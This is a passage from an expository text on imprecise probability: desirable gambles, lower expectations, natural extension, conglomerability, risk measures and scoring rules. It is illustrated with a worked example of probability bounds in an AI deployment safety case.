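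The stricter version does not need a separate axiom against gambles that can lose and cannot gain. If R contained such a gamble X, it would also contain −X, which can gain and cannot lose, and by addition it would contain their sum, the zero gamble, which this version excludes. This gives a test for a list of judgements, which *Results about Sets of Desirable Gamble Sets* (Campbell-Moore, 2024) states as a standard result. The test adds to the list every gamble that can gain and cannot lose. Some coherent set contains all of these gambles exactly when no combination of them with positive weights equals the zero gamble.

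### From gambles to prices

Buying X at price *s* amounts to accepting the gamble X − *s*. The lower expectation of X is the highest price at which buying X is acceptable, or more exactly the supremum of the acceptable prices:

lower *E*(X) = sup {*s* : X − *s* is in R}.

The definition leaves open whether the assessor would buy at exactly this price or only at every price below it. The upper expectation is the lowest acceptable selling price, defined in the same way from *s* − X. Selling X for *s* is the same transaction as buying −X for −*s*, so upper *E*(X) = −lower *E*(−X). For a bet I_A, the two prices are the lower and upper probabilities of A. An assessor who writes *P*(S) ≤ 0.05 therefore offers to sell, for 0.05 units, a ticket that pays 1 unit if a serious but contained incident happens.

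Lower expectations that come from acceptable gambles obey three axioms of their own:

- lower *E*(X) ≥ min X
- lower *E*(λX) = λ lower *E*(X) for λ > 0
- lower *E*(X + Y) ≥ lower *E*(X) + lower *E*(Y)

Each follows from an axiom about gambles. The gamble X − min X cannot lose, so buying X at its smallest reward is always acceptable. Multiplying an acceptable purchase by λ gives another acceptable purchase at λ times the price, which is positive homogeneity. An assessor who accepts X − *s* and Y − *t* must also accept their sum, which buys X + Y for *s* + *t*. This property is superadditivity.

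Superadditivity is an inequality because a bundle of gambles can be worth more than the sum of its parts. In the running example, N has lower probability 0.945 and S has lower probability 0, but a ticket that pays if either happens is worth at least 0.995 to the assessor, since it pays unless there is a catastrophe. Someone who holds a ticket on each is paid the same whichever of the two occurs. If the inequality is an equality for every pair of gambles, buying and selling prices coincide, and the lower expectation is the expected value under a single distribution.

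De Cooman and Miranda show what these axioms permit for a die that someone knows nothing about. The evidence is the same for all six faces, so each should have the same lower probability. Six tickets, one for each face, together always pay exactly 1 unit, so by superadditivity this lower probability can be at most 1/6. Every value from 0 to 1/6 is coherent. A value of 0 expresses ignorance about the die, and only 1/6 expresses the belief that it is fair.

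### Solving the three-outcome example

The assessor's draft contains three judgements: *P*(S) ≤ 0.05, *P*(C) ≤ *P*(S)/10, and the colleague's *P*(C) ≤ 0.01. When the company puts all three in one safety case, it makes them as a single assessor.

Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, shows how to express judgements like the comparison between C and S, which do not set a price for a bet on any one event. The judgement that A is at least *c* times as probable as B means that I_A − *c* I_B has a lower expectation of at least 0. In his example of a football match with three outcomes, someone who judges a win at least as probable as a draw should be willing to take a gamble that pays 1 for a win and loses 1 for a draw.

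In the safety case, S is at least ten times as probable as C, so the assessor accepts I_S − 10 I_C and, by scaling, 0.1 I_S − I_C. The three judgements become three gambles:

| Judgement | Accepted gamble | Reward in N | Reward in S | Reward in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P*(S) ≤ 0.05 | 0.05 − I_S | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| *P*(C) ≤ *P*(S)/10 | 0.1 I_S − I_C | 0 | 0.1 | −1 |
| *P*(C) ≤ 0.01 | 0.01 − I_C | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.99 |

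Now take a tenth of the gamble on S and add the gamble that compares S with C. The bets on S cancel:

0.1(0.05 − I_S) + (0.1 I_S − I_C) = 0.005 − I_C.

The assessor is therefore committed to selling a bet on catastrophe for 0.005. The draft's price of 0.01 is twice what its own statements already make acceptable.

The theory distinguishes two faults in a list of judgements, sure loss and incoherence. A list incurs a sure loss if some combination of the accepted gambles, with non-negative weights, loses in every outcome. The draft avoids sure loss because the distribution (0.97, 0.028, 0.002) gives each of the three gambles a positive expected value. Every such combination therefore has an expected value of at least zero under that distribution, so it cannot lose in every outcome. A list is coherent if it avoids sure loss and every bound is as tight as the rest of the list implies. The draft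 is incoherent because its bound on C is looser than the rest of the list implies.

Natural extension corrects the fault by replacing each bound with the tightest one that follows from the judgements and the axioms. For the upper probability of C, this is the smallest price *s* for which there are weights *a*, *b* and *c*, none of them negative, such that in every outcome

*s* − I_C ≥ *a*(0.05 − I_S) + *b*(0.1 I_S − I_C) + *c*(0.01 − I_C).

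The right-hand side is a gamble that the assessor must accept. If selling the bet on C for *s* pays at least as much whatever happens, the assessor must accept that too. Writing the condition out for each outcome gives

- N: *s* ≥ 0.05*a* + 0.01*c*
- S: *s* ≥ −0.95*a* + 0.1*b* + 0.01*c*
- C: *s* − 1 ≥ 0.05*a* − *b* − 0.99*c*

Minimising *s* under these inequalities is a linear programme, which standard software can solve even with thousands of judgements. This one can be solved by hand. The weights *a* = 0.1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0 give *s* = 0.005. Multiplying the three inequalities by 0.945, 0.05 and 0.005 and adding them cancels the terms in *a* and *b*, leaving *s* − 0.005 ≥ 0.005*c*, so no weights can bring *s* below 0.005. The three multipliers are the probabilities at the corner of the previous section's triangle where a catastrophe is most probable.

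A reviewer can use the weights to see how the bound on C depends on each judgement. Because *c* is zero, the colleague's judgement contributes nothing to the bound. Because *a* is 0.1, any increase in the bound on S raises the bound on C by a tenth as much. If the incident logs supported only *P*(S) ≤ 0.06, for example, the bound on C would be 0.006. Published safety cases rarely let a reader trace a conclusion back to its premises in this way.

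The same method also yields the lower bound on N. The combination is

1.1(0.05 − I_S) + (0.1 I_S − I_C) = I_N − 0.945,

so the assessor must be willing to pay 0.945 for a bet that no serious incident will happen.

Incoherence of this kind is a mild fault. Readers who relied on 0.01 would learn less than the assessor could have told them, but nothing false about what the assessor accepts. Correcting it by natural extension carries a risk, though, because that method takes the judgements as given. The colleague, who worked separately on threat models, was only willing to say 0.01, which may be a sign that the assessor has underestimated how easily a contained incident escalates. If the assessor reconsidered and would say only that C is at most a fifth as likely as S, the implied bound would be 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the draft would be coherent with the colleague's sentence unchanged. The axioms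 show that the stated bound is looser than the other judgements imply, but the assessor has to decide whether to lower the bound or weaken a judgement.

### A second assessor and a sure loss

Suppose that a second assessor now reviews the draft and insists on a minimum: the probability of C is at least 0.006. This means paying 0.006 for a bet on catastrophe, or accepting I_C − 0.006. Combining this gamble with the two that produced the bound of 0.005 gives

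(I_C − 0.006) + 0.1(0.05 − I_S) + (0.1 I_S − I_C) = −0.001.

Nothing uncertain remains on the right-hand side. Anyone who accepts these gambles loses 0.001 units in every outcome:

| Gamble | N | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| I_C − 0.006 | −0.006 | −0.006 | 0.994 |
| 0.1(0.05 − I_S) | 0.005 | −0.095 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 I_S − I_C | 0 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Total | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

By the scaling axiom, the assessor must also accept a million times this combination, and lose 1,000 units.

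A reviewer could easily miss the contradiction. The draft's direct bounds on the probability of C are now 0.006 and 0.01, which looks like a sensible range. The conflict arises only through two statements about contained incidents, which may be in another chapter and rest on another team's evidence. In a safety case with hundreds of claims, people are unlikely to find such conflicts by reading, but a linear programme would find them.

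Natural extension cannot correct a set of accepted gambles that incurs a sure loss. De Cooman and Miranda compare natural extension to deduction in logic, where every statement follows from a contradiction. Similarly, every gamble becomes acceptable once some combination of accepted gambles loses whatever happens, and the formula for the lower expectation then returns infinity for any gamble. Here the credal set is empty, because no distribution gives C a probability that is both at most 0.005 and at least 0.006.

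Someone has to withdraw or weaken a judgement before the safety case can support any conclusion. Raising the bound on S to 0.06 would remove the contradiction, and so would letting C be up to 0.12 times as likely as S. The second assessor could also withdraw or weaken their judgement. The axioms give no reason to prefer any of these changes, so the choice must depend on which judgement has the weakest evidence. The company could instead report the two assessors' opinions separately, since each is consistent on its own and the sure loss arises only when the company adopts both in one safety case.

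### The envelope theorem

So far the example has gone back and forth between gambles and probabilities as if they were two descriptions of the same thing. The envelope theorem justifies this. It has two parts:

- If M is a non-empty, closed and convex set of probability distributions, the smallest expected value of each gamble over M is a coherent lower expectation.
- Every coherent lower expectation arises in this way from exactly one such set M.

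A lower expectation defined on all gambles is coherent if it satisfies the three axioms above, which require it to be at least the gamble's minimum, positively homogeneous and superadditive. By the theorem, a lower expectation satisfies these axioms exactly when it is the smallest expected value over some credal set. For incomplete lists of judgements, De Cooman and Miranda add that a list avoids sure loss exactly when at least one distribution satisfies every judgement on it, and that its natural extension gives each gamble its smallest expected value over all such distributions.

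One direction of the proof shows that the three axioms hold for any set M. The expected value of X under any distribution is at least min X, and multiplying X by λ multiplies its expected value by λ. The smallest expected value of a sum is at least the sum of the smallest expected values, because both gambles in the sum are evaluated under the same distribution, while each gamble alone can be evaluated under its own worst distribution.

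To prove the other direction, we start from a coherent lower expectation and find the set of probabilities. With finitely many outcomes, the proof is geometric, because each gamble is a point with one coordinate for each outcome.

Let D be the set of all gambles X with lower *E*(X) ≥ 0. D is a convex cone by homogeneity and superadditivity, so it contains all positive multiples and all sums of its members. It also contains every gamble whose payoff is never negative, and it includes its boundary.

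Take any gamble Y outside D. By a standard theorem of geometry, some hyperplane (a flat surface) through the origin separates Y from the cone. This means there are weights *w*, one for each outcome, such that the weighted sum of rewards is at least 0 for every gamble in D and negative for Y. None of the weights can be negative, because D contains the bet on each single outcome, and the weighted sum of that bet is the weight of the outcome. The weights cannot all be zero, because the sum for Y is negative. Dividing them by their total therefore gives a probability distribution under which every gamble in D has an expected value of at least 0 and Y has a negative one.

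Let M be the set of all distributions under which no gamble in D has a negative expected value. A gamble belongs to D exactly when its expected value is at least 0 under every member of M, since for any gamble outside D the separating hyperplane gives a member of M under which its expected value is negative. Lower *E*(X) is the largest *s* for which X − *s* is in D. Since X − *s* is in D exactly when *s* is at most the expected value of X under every member of M, lower *E*(X) is the smallest expected value of X over M.

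The theorem still holds for infinitely many outcomes, with a suitable definition of "closed" and probabilities that need only be additive over finitely many events. De Cooman and Miranda refer to Walley's 1991 book for the proofs.

In the running example, M is the triangle from the previous section, and it is enough to check a gamble at the three corners, which give C the probabilities 0, 0 and 0.005. A gamble that gains 1 unit without a catastrophe and loses 20 units with one has expected values of 1, 1 and 0.895 there. Its lower expectation is 0.895, so the assessor should accept it. If the loss is 2,000 units, the lower expectation is −9.005 and the upper expectation is still 1, so the judgements do not commit the assessor to accept the gamble or to take the opposite side.

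By the theorem, anyone who accepts the four axioms can describe their prices with a credal set. A single distribution is the special case in which each gamble's buying and selling prices are equal. Precise Bayesians must also assume this equality for every gamble. The assumption may be reasonable for a well-tested valve, but it does not follow from avoiding sure loss or from any of the four axioms. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* presents lower expectations, closed convex sets and sets of gambles as three representations of coherent assessments.

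### What a credal set leaves out

Sets of acceptable gambles can carry more information than credal sets. The extra information is about which boundary gambles, those with a lower expectation of exactly 0, an assessor accepts. Two assessors may have the same lower expectations, and so the same credal set, even though one accepts such a gamble and the other does not.

Sets of acceptable gambles match credal sets one-to-one only under a fixed rule for which boundary gambles to include. Zaffalon and Miranda use sets of "strictly desirable" gambles, which contain only the gambles with a positive lower expectation and those that can gain and cannot lose. Another option is to include every gamble with a lower expectation of at least 0. De Cooman and Miranda call these "almost-desirable" because the assessor accepts them once somebody adds any positive amount, however small, to the reward.

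Suppose a developer argues that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, and so uses a credal set containing only distributions with *P*(C) = 0. The gamble −I_C then has an expected value of 0 under every distribution in the set, and so does a million times that gamble. An assessor who accepted every gamble with a lower expectation of at least 0, including those on the boundary, would agree to bear the loss from a catastrophe for no reward, which the rejection axiom forbids. The corresponding axiom for almost-desirable gambles is weaker and only rules out gambles that lose in every outcome.

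The boundary also matters when an event has probability zero. Suppose that a serious incident of some kind has just happened, so that the outcome is S or C, and staff do not yet know which. How probable is a catastrophe now? With gambles, one can answer by considering bets that take effect only if there is an incident. The assessor accepts 0.1 I_S − I_C, which pays nothing in N and is already a bet of this kind. Multiplied by 10/11, it becomes

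(1/11) I_S − (10/11) I_C,

which amounts to selling a bet on C for 1/11, on condition that there is an incident. So the probability of catastrophe, given an incident, is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. This agrees with common sense, since the assessor thinks that contained incidents are at least ten times as likely as catastrophes.

The credal set alone does not yield this answer. It contains the distribution (1, 0, 0), under which there will be no incident, so the lower probability of an incident is 0. Zaffalon and Miranda's rule for conditioning a credal set gives vacuous bounds when the conditioning event has lower probability 0, so the probability of a catastrophe after an incident could be anything from 0 to 1. The comparison between S and C is lost because the gamble 0.1 I_S − I_C has a lower expectation of 0 and so is not strictly desirable.

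Walley describes the same gap with two tosses of a coin and notes that several different conditional probabilities are then coherent with the original set. He also mentions a modified rule that, in his example, amounts to removing the distribution that gives the observed event probability 0. In the safety case, removing (1, 0, 0) before conditioning again gives the bound of 1/11. But a reader who has only the credal set cannot know whether the assessor would accept that rule.

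Such gaps are probably common in safety cases, because few assessors will claim that an incident has at least some positive probability. A developer that wants its case to stay useful after an incident should therefore state its comparative and conditional judgements alongside any credal set.

De Bock and de Cooman generalise gambles in another direction, by letting the assessor say that at least one gamble in a group is desirable without saying which. This can represent the set from the previous section that contained only two probabilities of "safe", 0.1 and 0.9. Swapping limited release for launch gains 0.4 if the model is safe and loses 0.6 if it isn't, while swapping it for withdrawal loses 0.6 if the model is safe and gains 0.4 if it isn't. The swap for launch has a positive expected value at a probability of 0.9, and the swap for withdrawal has one at 0.1, so at least one of them is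 desirable in either case. Neither swap is desirable at 0.5, which a convex set would have to include. An assessor can therefore reject limited release by saying that at least one of the swaps is desirable, even though no convex set with those two endpoints supports the rejection.

### A disputed fifth axiom

Walley proposed a further axiom, conglomerability. It concerns partitions, which divide the possible outcomes into cells so that each outcome belongs to exactly one cell. Suppose that for every cell B of a partition, the assessor accepts the gamble that pays the same as a gamble X if B occurs and nothing otherwise. The assessor must then accept X itself. In symbols, if I_B X is in R for every cell B of a partition, then X is in R.

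With finitely many outcomes, conglomerability adds no new requirement, because X is the sum of its parts and the assessor already accepts sums. The three-outcome example therefore satisfies it. But the addition axiom covers only sums of finitely many gambles, and many statistical models have infinitely many outcomes, for example when the chance that a safeguard fails can be any number between 0 and 1.

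De Finetti discovered in 1930 that conglomerability can fail. Suppose, for example, that someone is so unsure of the size of two whole numbers, *m* and *n*, that on learning either one they would be practically certain the other was larger. Let X be a gamble that wins 1 unit if *n* is larger than *m* and loses 2 otherwise. This person accepts X given any value of *m*, so by conglomerability they must accept it outright. Let Y be the same gamble with *m* and *n* swapped. They accept Y given any value of *n*, so they must accept it outright too. But at most one of the gambles can win, so together they lose at least 1 unit whatever the numbers are.

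We can either keep the axiom and judge the person's opinions irrational, as Walley would, or drop it, as de Finetti and Williams did. Dropping it allows the person to refuse X today even though they would accept it tomorrow after learning *m*, whatever *m* turned out to be.

Miranda and Zaffalon, in *Conglomerable coherence*, report an argument for the conglomerability axiom. If people commit from the start to letting their present conditional opinions determine how they will act later, then without conglomerability their present and future behaviour can be plainly inconsistent. The argument applies only to people who have made that commitment, which seems to include a developer that writes down in advance how each possible test result will change its decision.

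The case for Williams is that his theory is simpler and excludes less. It combines only finitely many gambles, and conditioning events need not form a partition. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (2015) treats Walley's approach as a thorough study of the conglomerable case, suitable for anyone who feels that conglomerability does not rule out significant models in their problem. Miranda and Zaffalon find that Walley's definition of coherence for conditional lower expectations fails to capture everything that conglomerability implies. They show that the discrepancy disappears if every conditioning event has a positive lower probability, or if each partition refines the one before it.

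De Cooman and Hermans (2008), in *Imprecise Probability Trees*, agree with Walley that conglomerability is desirable, but they require it only for the partitions on which someone actually intends to condition. They call the full axiom, which covers every partition, very strong and somewhat controversial. In their setting, events unfold step by step along a tree, and each relevant partition is a set of situations at which an observer might pause and reassess.

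This restricted version seems to be enough for most safety cases. If a developer will run 1,000 tests and condition only on the number of failures, the partition has 1,001 cells and the addition axiom covers it, even if the chance of failure can take infinitely many values. The dispute matters again when a statistician specifies the probability of the test results given each possible chance of failure and then averages over those chances, because the possible chances form an infinite partition.

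## Whether the axioms bind a claim about catastrophe

The authors of a safety case report a judgement about risk, and they do not offer to bet on it. The usual argument that rules about gambles apply to them anyway has four premises:

- Anyone who states a probability, or a bound on one, takes on a commitment to accept certain gambles.
- The rewards of these gambles are linear in utility.
- Anyone who accepts several gambles separately must accept them together.
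- If the accepted gambles together lose whatever happens, something is wrong with the statements behind them.

If all four are true, the draft in which a second assessor insists that *P*(C) is at least 0.006 is defective, because it leads to a loss of 0.001 units in every outcome. The argument also depends on the assumption that accepting a gamble does not affect the outcome, which is doubtful when the gamble is a deployment.

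### Bets that nobody can settle

The first premise is open to doubt even for ordinary risks, since people refuse bets for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Williamson raises this objection to credal sets. Somebody may refuse all bets except at extremely favourable odds, so separate buying and selling prices reveal little about what they believe. A single price at which they would take either side is more informative. Mark Kaplan answers that a person forced to name a number may say 0.8 without having any reason to choose it. Demanding one number can produce an unsupported one, but a wide range in a safety case might reflect either thin evidence or only a developer's reluctance to commit itself.

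Bets on catastrophe are also hard to settle. Courts and banks would probably survive a catastrophe on the scale of the running example, but the parties could argue for years about whether the model caused it. If the catastrophe were human extinction, nobody would be left to pay. Someone who gives extinction a probability of 0.25 could then sell a bet on it for 0.001 without ever losing money, so the price would not reveal their opinion.

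Prices can also be misleading in less extreme cases. Suppose an assessor gives C a probability of 0.005 but expects a unit of reward to be worth only half as much after a catastrophe. They will pay about 0.0025 for a bet on C, and a reader who took this price for a probability would underestimate the assessor's probability by half. Theories of this kind need a further condition to separate probabilities from utilities, which Zaffalon and Miranda call state independence. Roughly, it requires that the value of a prize not depend on which outcome occurs.

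Walley's lottery tickets keep rewards linear in utility, which helps with the second premise. Suppose one unit is a thousand tickets in a lottery with a million tickets and one modest prize. The assessor then loses only one ticket from the contradiction in the draft, and no bet on a single event puts more than a thousand tickets at risk. But the method still requires someone to hold the draw after a catastrophe, and the prize must still be worth having then.

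A better reply is that no bet has to take place. Calling 0.1 I_S − I_C acceptable can simply mean that its expected value is at least 0, or equivalently that *P*(C) ≤ *P*(S)/10. A sure loss then means that no probability distribution satisfies all the statements in the document, which is a defect even if no one exploits it. If a regulator set a limit of 0.0055 on the probability of catastrophe, one chapter of the draft would imply that the system meets the limit and another that it does not.

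This reply achieves less than de Finetti wanted. He wanted to prove that a rational person's opinions must obey the laws of probability, and a proof that starts from expected values cannot show this. That hardly matters for a safety case, because an author who writes that the probability of C is at most 0.01 has already agreed to speak in probabilities and only has to do so consistently. If a developer writes "very unlikely" instead, the axioms do not constrain its claim until it says which numbers the words cover.

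Those who want a deeper foundation can start from preferences between options instead of bets. Zaffalon and Miranda prove that the theory of acceptable gambles is equivalent to a standard theory of incomplete preferences, provided there is a worst option and gambles may offer several kinds of prize. That theory itself assumes mixture independence, which requires that if one prefers option A to option B, one must also prefer a lottery between A and some third option to the same lottery with B in A's place.

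### Limited liability

Lottery tickets can measure belief, but no number of tickets for a modest prize could represent the harm of a catastrophe. To treat deployment itself as a gamble, we need units that count everybody's gains and losses. Suppose that in such units deployment pays

1 − 1000 I_C,

which is a gain of 1 without a catastrophe and a loss of 999 with one. At the assessor's upper probability of 0.005, the expected value is 1 − 1000 × 0.005 = −4.

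The developer may see a different gamble. If bankruptcy or the law limits its loss to 50 units, its own expected value is

0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 50 = 0.745.

The expected value for everyone else is −4.745. The developer's expected value is positive for every distribution in the credal set, since none of them gives C a probability above 0.005. So a coherent developer who shares the assessor's opinions about the risk should accept a gamble that may be very bad for the world. Deployment is worthwhile for the developer if the probability of catastrophe is below 1/51, or about 0.02, but when everyone's losses are counted, it is worthwhile only if that probability is below 0.001. If the probability is between these two figures, the cap makes a harmful gamble attractive to the developer.

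The cap also makes the developer violate the scaling axiom, if we describe each gamble by its effect on everyone. If the same deployment were a twentieth of the size, a catastrophe would cause a loss of 49.95 units, the cap would never apply, and the developer's expected value would be −0.2. The developer should therefore refuse the small gamble and accept the one twenty times larger, whereas a cautious person might well do the reverse.

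If a safety case took its probabilities from the prices at which the developer would really trade, they would mix what the company believes with what it would have to pay. The bounds would shift if the company bought insurance, although the model would be no safer. The gambles in a safety case should therefore be hypothetical ones in a neutral currency, and should reflect only what the assessor believes. Whoever decides on deployment can then apply the bounds to the whole loss. A regulator and a developer can share a credal set and still disagree about deployment because they count different losses. If the safety case keeps beliefs and losses separate, readers can see why they disagree.

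### Twenty deployments under one ceiling

A common type of safety rule conflicts with the third premise, that acceptable gambles remain acceptable together. If a regulator permits any deployment whose upper probability of catastrophe is at most 0.001, a company could propose twenty deployments with an upper probability of 0.0005 each, and all of them would pass. If the company instead submitted all twenty as a single programme, the upper probability of at least one catastrophe could be as high as 0.01, and the same rule would then reject the programme.

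When nothing is known about how events depend on each other, the probability that at least one of them happens can be anything from the largest of their individual probabilities to the sum of them all. If every deployment has a probability of exactly 0.0005, the probability for the programme lies between 0.0005 and

20 × 0.0005 = 0.01.

The lower figure is correct if a single shared flaw would cause all twenty catastrophes together, and the upper figure is correct if no two can happen together. Assuming independence would hardly help, since it gives about 0.00995. The programme's upper probability is ten times the ceiling, so the regulator would have to reject the programme.

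The credal set obeys the addition axiom. For each deployment, the assessor is willing to sell a bet on catastrophe for 0.0005, so by addition the assessor must be willing to sell all twenty bets for 0.01. A buyer who holds all twenty gets at least as much as from one bet on "at least one catastrophe", so the assessor should sell that bet for 0.01 too. The ceiling rule violates addition, because each deployment passes it but the whole programme fails. A company could exploit this by splitting one risky deployment into many small ones.

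A rule based on expected value does not have this problem. If each deployment brings a gain of 1 and each catastrophe a loss of 1,000, every deployment has a lower expectation of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the programme of twenty has a lower expectation of at least 10. On these figures the regulator should accept the programme despite its higher risk, because it also brings twenty benefits. A regulator who does not want to weigh benefits can keep a ceiling, but it has to apply to the total risk, with each deployment using up part of it.

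The addition axiom applies to gambles whose rewards add up, and the harms from catastrophes may not. A society that could recover from one catastrophe might not recover from three in the same year, and the third would then do more harm than the first. Extinction, however, can happen only once, so a second deployment capable of causing it could not add that harm again. In either case, the payoff from running twenty deployments is not the sum of twenty separate payoffs. The axiom therefore does not commit an assessor who accepts each deployment on its own to accepting all of them, and the assessor has to evaluate the whole programme as a single gamble.

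### Weaker axioms

Some theories drop the addition axiom, the scaling axiom or both. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (Miranda and Zaffalon, 2022) keeps only three principles: gaining money is desirable, losing it is undesirable, and people value money on a logically consistent scale. The paper responds to the economist Maurice Allais, who pointed out in 1953 that reasonable-looking choices can conflict with expected utility.

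They replace addition and scaling with a closure operator, a rule that takes the gambles someone accepts and returns all the gambles that person must then accept. The returned set must include the original gambles, accepting more gambles must never remove any from the returned set, and applying the rule a second time must add nothing. The usual theory is the special case where the rule returns all sums and positive multiples of the accepted gambles. A much weaker rule returns only gambles that pay at least as much as an accepted gamble in every outcome.

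Dropping addition can lead to a sure loss, as one of their examples with two outcomes shows. An assessor who accepts the gambles (−1, 1) and (1, −2), and follows a rule that allows multiples but not sums, will pay up to 1/2 for the gamble (−2, 3) and up to 4/3 for (3, −2). Buying both at those prices costs about 1.83, but together they pay exactly 1 whatever happens.

The contradiction in the draft safety case is a good test of how much one can give up. It came from three accepted gambles: 0.05 − I_S, 0.1 I_S − I_C and I_C − 0.006. None of them loses in every outcome, and no two of them do so together, even after rescaling. An assessor who never has to add up all three can therefore keep them all. If the assessor has to accept sums, ten copies of the second gamble, ten of the third and one of the first give

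10(0.1 I_S − I_C) + 10(I_C − 0.006) + (0.05 − I_S) = −0.01.

Requiring the assessor to accept weighted averages of the gambles is also enough to guarantee a loss. Dividing this combination by 21 gives a weighted average of the three gambles, which still loses 1/2100 of a unit in every outcome.

| If accepting some gambles also commits the assessor to | Sure loss in the draft? |
|---|---|
| gambles that pay at least as much in every outcome | No |
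| those and their positive multiples | No |
| those and their sums | Yes |
| those and their weighted averages | Yes |
| those, their sums and their positive multiples | Yes |

The consistency check does not require anyone to accept ever larger stakes. Someone who would refuse a gamble on catastrophe at a million times the stakes, but would mix small gambles in fixed proportions, also has to correct the draft.

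Credal sets depend on addition in the same way. In Miranda and Zaffalon's theory, each price fits some set of distributions, but there may be no single distribution that fits all the prices, even if no buying price exceeds the corresponding selling price. They show that such a distribution exists whenever accepted gambles can be added. They do not regard its absence as a problem, since credal sets are not central to their theory, but it would leave a developer with no credal set to publish. Without addition, conglomerability can also fail with finitely many outcomes. In one example, four outcomes are split into two pairs. Given either pair, the assessor accepts a gamble that loses 1 on the first outcome and wins 1 on the second, but does not accept the combined gamble (−1, 1, −1, 1).

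Finance has produced the same mathematics independently. In 1999, Philippe Artzner and three colleagues proposed axioms for a coherent risk measure, a number ρ(X) that gives the capital one must add to a position X to make it acceptable. Leaving interest aside, their axioms are

- ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) if X pays at least as much as Y in every outcome
- ρ(X + *a*) = ρ(X) − *a* for any fixed amount *a*
- ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for λ > 0
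- ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y)

These are the rules for lower expectations with the sign reversed:

ρ(X) = −lower *E*(X).

The fourth axiom, for example, becomes superadditivity. By the envelope theorem, a coherent risk measure is therefore the largest expected loss over some credal set. If deployment pays 1 − 1000 I_C and the upper probability of C is 0.005, the measure is 4, so deployment would be acceptable only with a further guaranteed benefit of at least 4 units.

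Artzner and his colleagues objected to value at risk, a measure banks commonly used. It is the loss that a position exceeds with no more than some small probability, such as 0.001. For one of the twenty deployments, value at risk is −1 (a gain), because a catastrophe has probability 0.0005 and so does not affect it. For all twenty together, value at risk is 980 if the catastrophes are independent. The regulator's ceiling has the same flaw, because it too ignores any harm whose probability is small enough.

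Convex risk measures replace the last two axioms with a single weaker condition on averages: for *t* between 0 and 1, ρ(*t*X + (1 − *t*)Y) is at most *t*ρ(X) + (1 − *t*)ρ(Y). Such a measure works like a credal set in which some distributions carry a penalty. The value of a gamble is the minimum, over all the distributions, of its expected value plus the distribution's penalty.

Suppose an assessor considers two probabilities of catastrophe, 0.001 with no penalty and 0.005 with a penalty of 5, and values a gamble by adding each penalty to the corresponding expected value and taking the lower result. A gamble that pays 2 − 1000 I_C has expected values of 1 and −3, which become 1 and 2 after the penalty, so its value is 1 and the assessor accepts it. At ten times the size, the expected values are 10 and −30, which become 10 and −25, so the assessor refuses. The higher probability therefore affects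 the decision only when the stakes are large enough.

This seems a reasonable attitude to catastrophe, and limited liability produces the opposite. If doing nothing has a risk of 0, a convex risk measure that accepts a gamble also accepts the same gamble at a twentieth of the size. The developer with capped losses fails even this weaker test. However, the penalties also need evidence, and an assessor who cannot support a single probability may also be unable to justify a penalty of 5 rather than 4. An ordinary credal set avoids this problem by giving every distribution in it a penalty of 0.

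### Scoring forecasts instead of betting

De Finetti had a second argument for the laws of probability, based on accuracy. It uses a scoring rule, which penalises a forecast by its distance from the truth. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.3 and no catastrophe a probability of 0.8, which add up to 1.1. The total squared-error penalty is 1.13 if there is a catastrophe and 0.13 if there isn't. Forecasts of 0.25 and 0.75 would receive lower penalties in both cases, 1.125 and 0.125. This comparison doesn't require a bookmaker, and it works for extinction because nobody has to be there to calculate the score.

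The result generalises to strictly proper scoring rules, under which every probability forecast has a better expected score, calculated from its own probabilities, than any other forecast. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Pruss (2021) credits Predd and colleagues with the basic theorem. If there are finitely many outcomes and the rule is also continuous and additive, then for any inconsistent forecast, some consistent forecast scores strictly better whatever happens. Pruss replaces continuity with a weaker condition and proves that no weaker condition would suffice.

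The argument is harder to make for credal sets. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) extended the Brier score to forecasts that consist of a lower and an upper probability, and found that no strictly proper rule for such forecasts can use real numbers as scores.

Two simple ways of scoring a range illustrate the difficulty. Suppose an assessor reports a range from 0.1 to 0.3. If we average the Brier penalties of the two ends, the range's penalty is 0.65 if the event happens and 0.05 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.2 would get 0.64 and 0.04, so the assessor would do better to report the midpoint. If we instead use the penalty of whichever end is closer to the truth, the range gets 0.49 and 0.01 and beats the midpoint, but a range from 0 to 1 gets a perfect score whatever happens.

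Adjusting the formula cannot remove the problem entirely. A forecast of a single event gets one score if the event happens and another if it doesn't, and we can plot the two scores as a point on a graph. If the scoring rule is continuous, the points for all precise forecasts form an unbroken curve. If the point for a range lies on the curve or on the side with worse scores, some precise forecast scores at least as well as the range whatever happens. If it lies on the side with better scores, the range scores at least as well as some precise forecast whatever happens. Either way, some forecaster has no reason based on accuracy to prefer their own forecast to another.

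Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use this result in *Scoring imprecise credences* to argue that one cannot accept both imprecise belief and all the usual assumptions about accuracy. They would give up strict immodesty, the principle that a rational person must regard their own state of belief as the only rational one, and keep the weaker principle that a rational person must not regard their own state as irrational. James Joyce would instead give up the assumption that a single number can always measure inaccuracy. Others take the result as a reason to reject imprecision, and Schoenfield's argument against credal sets starts from a simple version of it.

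Jason Konek replies that a set of acceptable gambles can go wrong in two ways, by including gambles that turn out to lose or by omitting gambles that turn out to win. Each assessor may decide how bad one error is compared with the other, so no single scoring rule has to suit everyone. He aims to show that for any coherent set, there is some scoring rule under which that set is unbeaten and every other unbeaten set is also coherent. That would support coherence without relying on bets, as the theorem about precise forecasts does.

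Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's proposal suits a safety case well, since a slightly looser bound can be just as honest. But a regulator would want a scoring rule that gives assessors a reason to report exactly what they believe, and neither reply provides one. A rule that treats several forecasts as equally rational does not penalise an assessor for choosing the most convenient one. If each assessor had a different rule, nobody could rank their records on one scale. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) describes the impossibility as a fundamental constraint on deterministic approaches, but offers a partial way around it.

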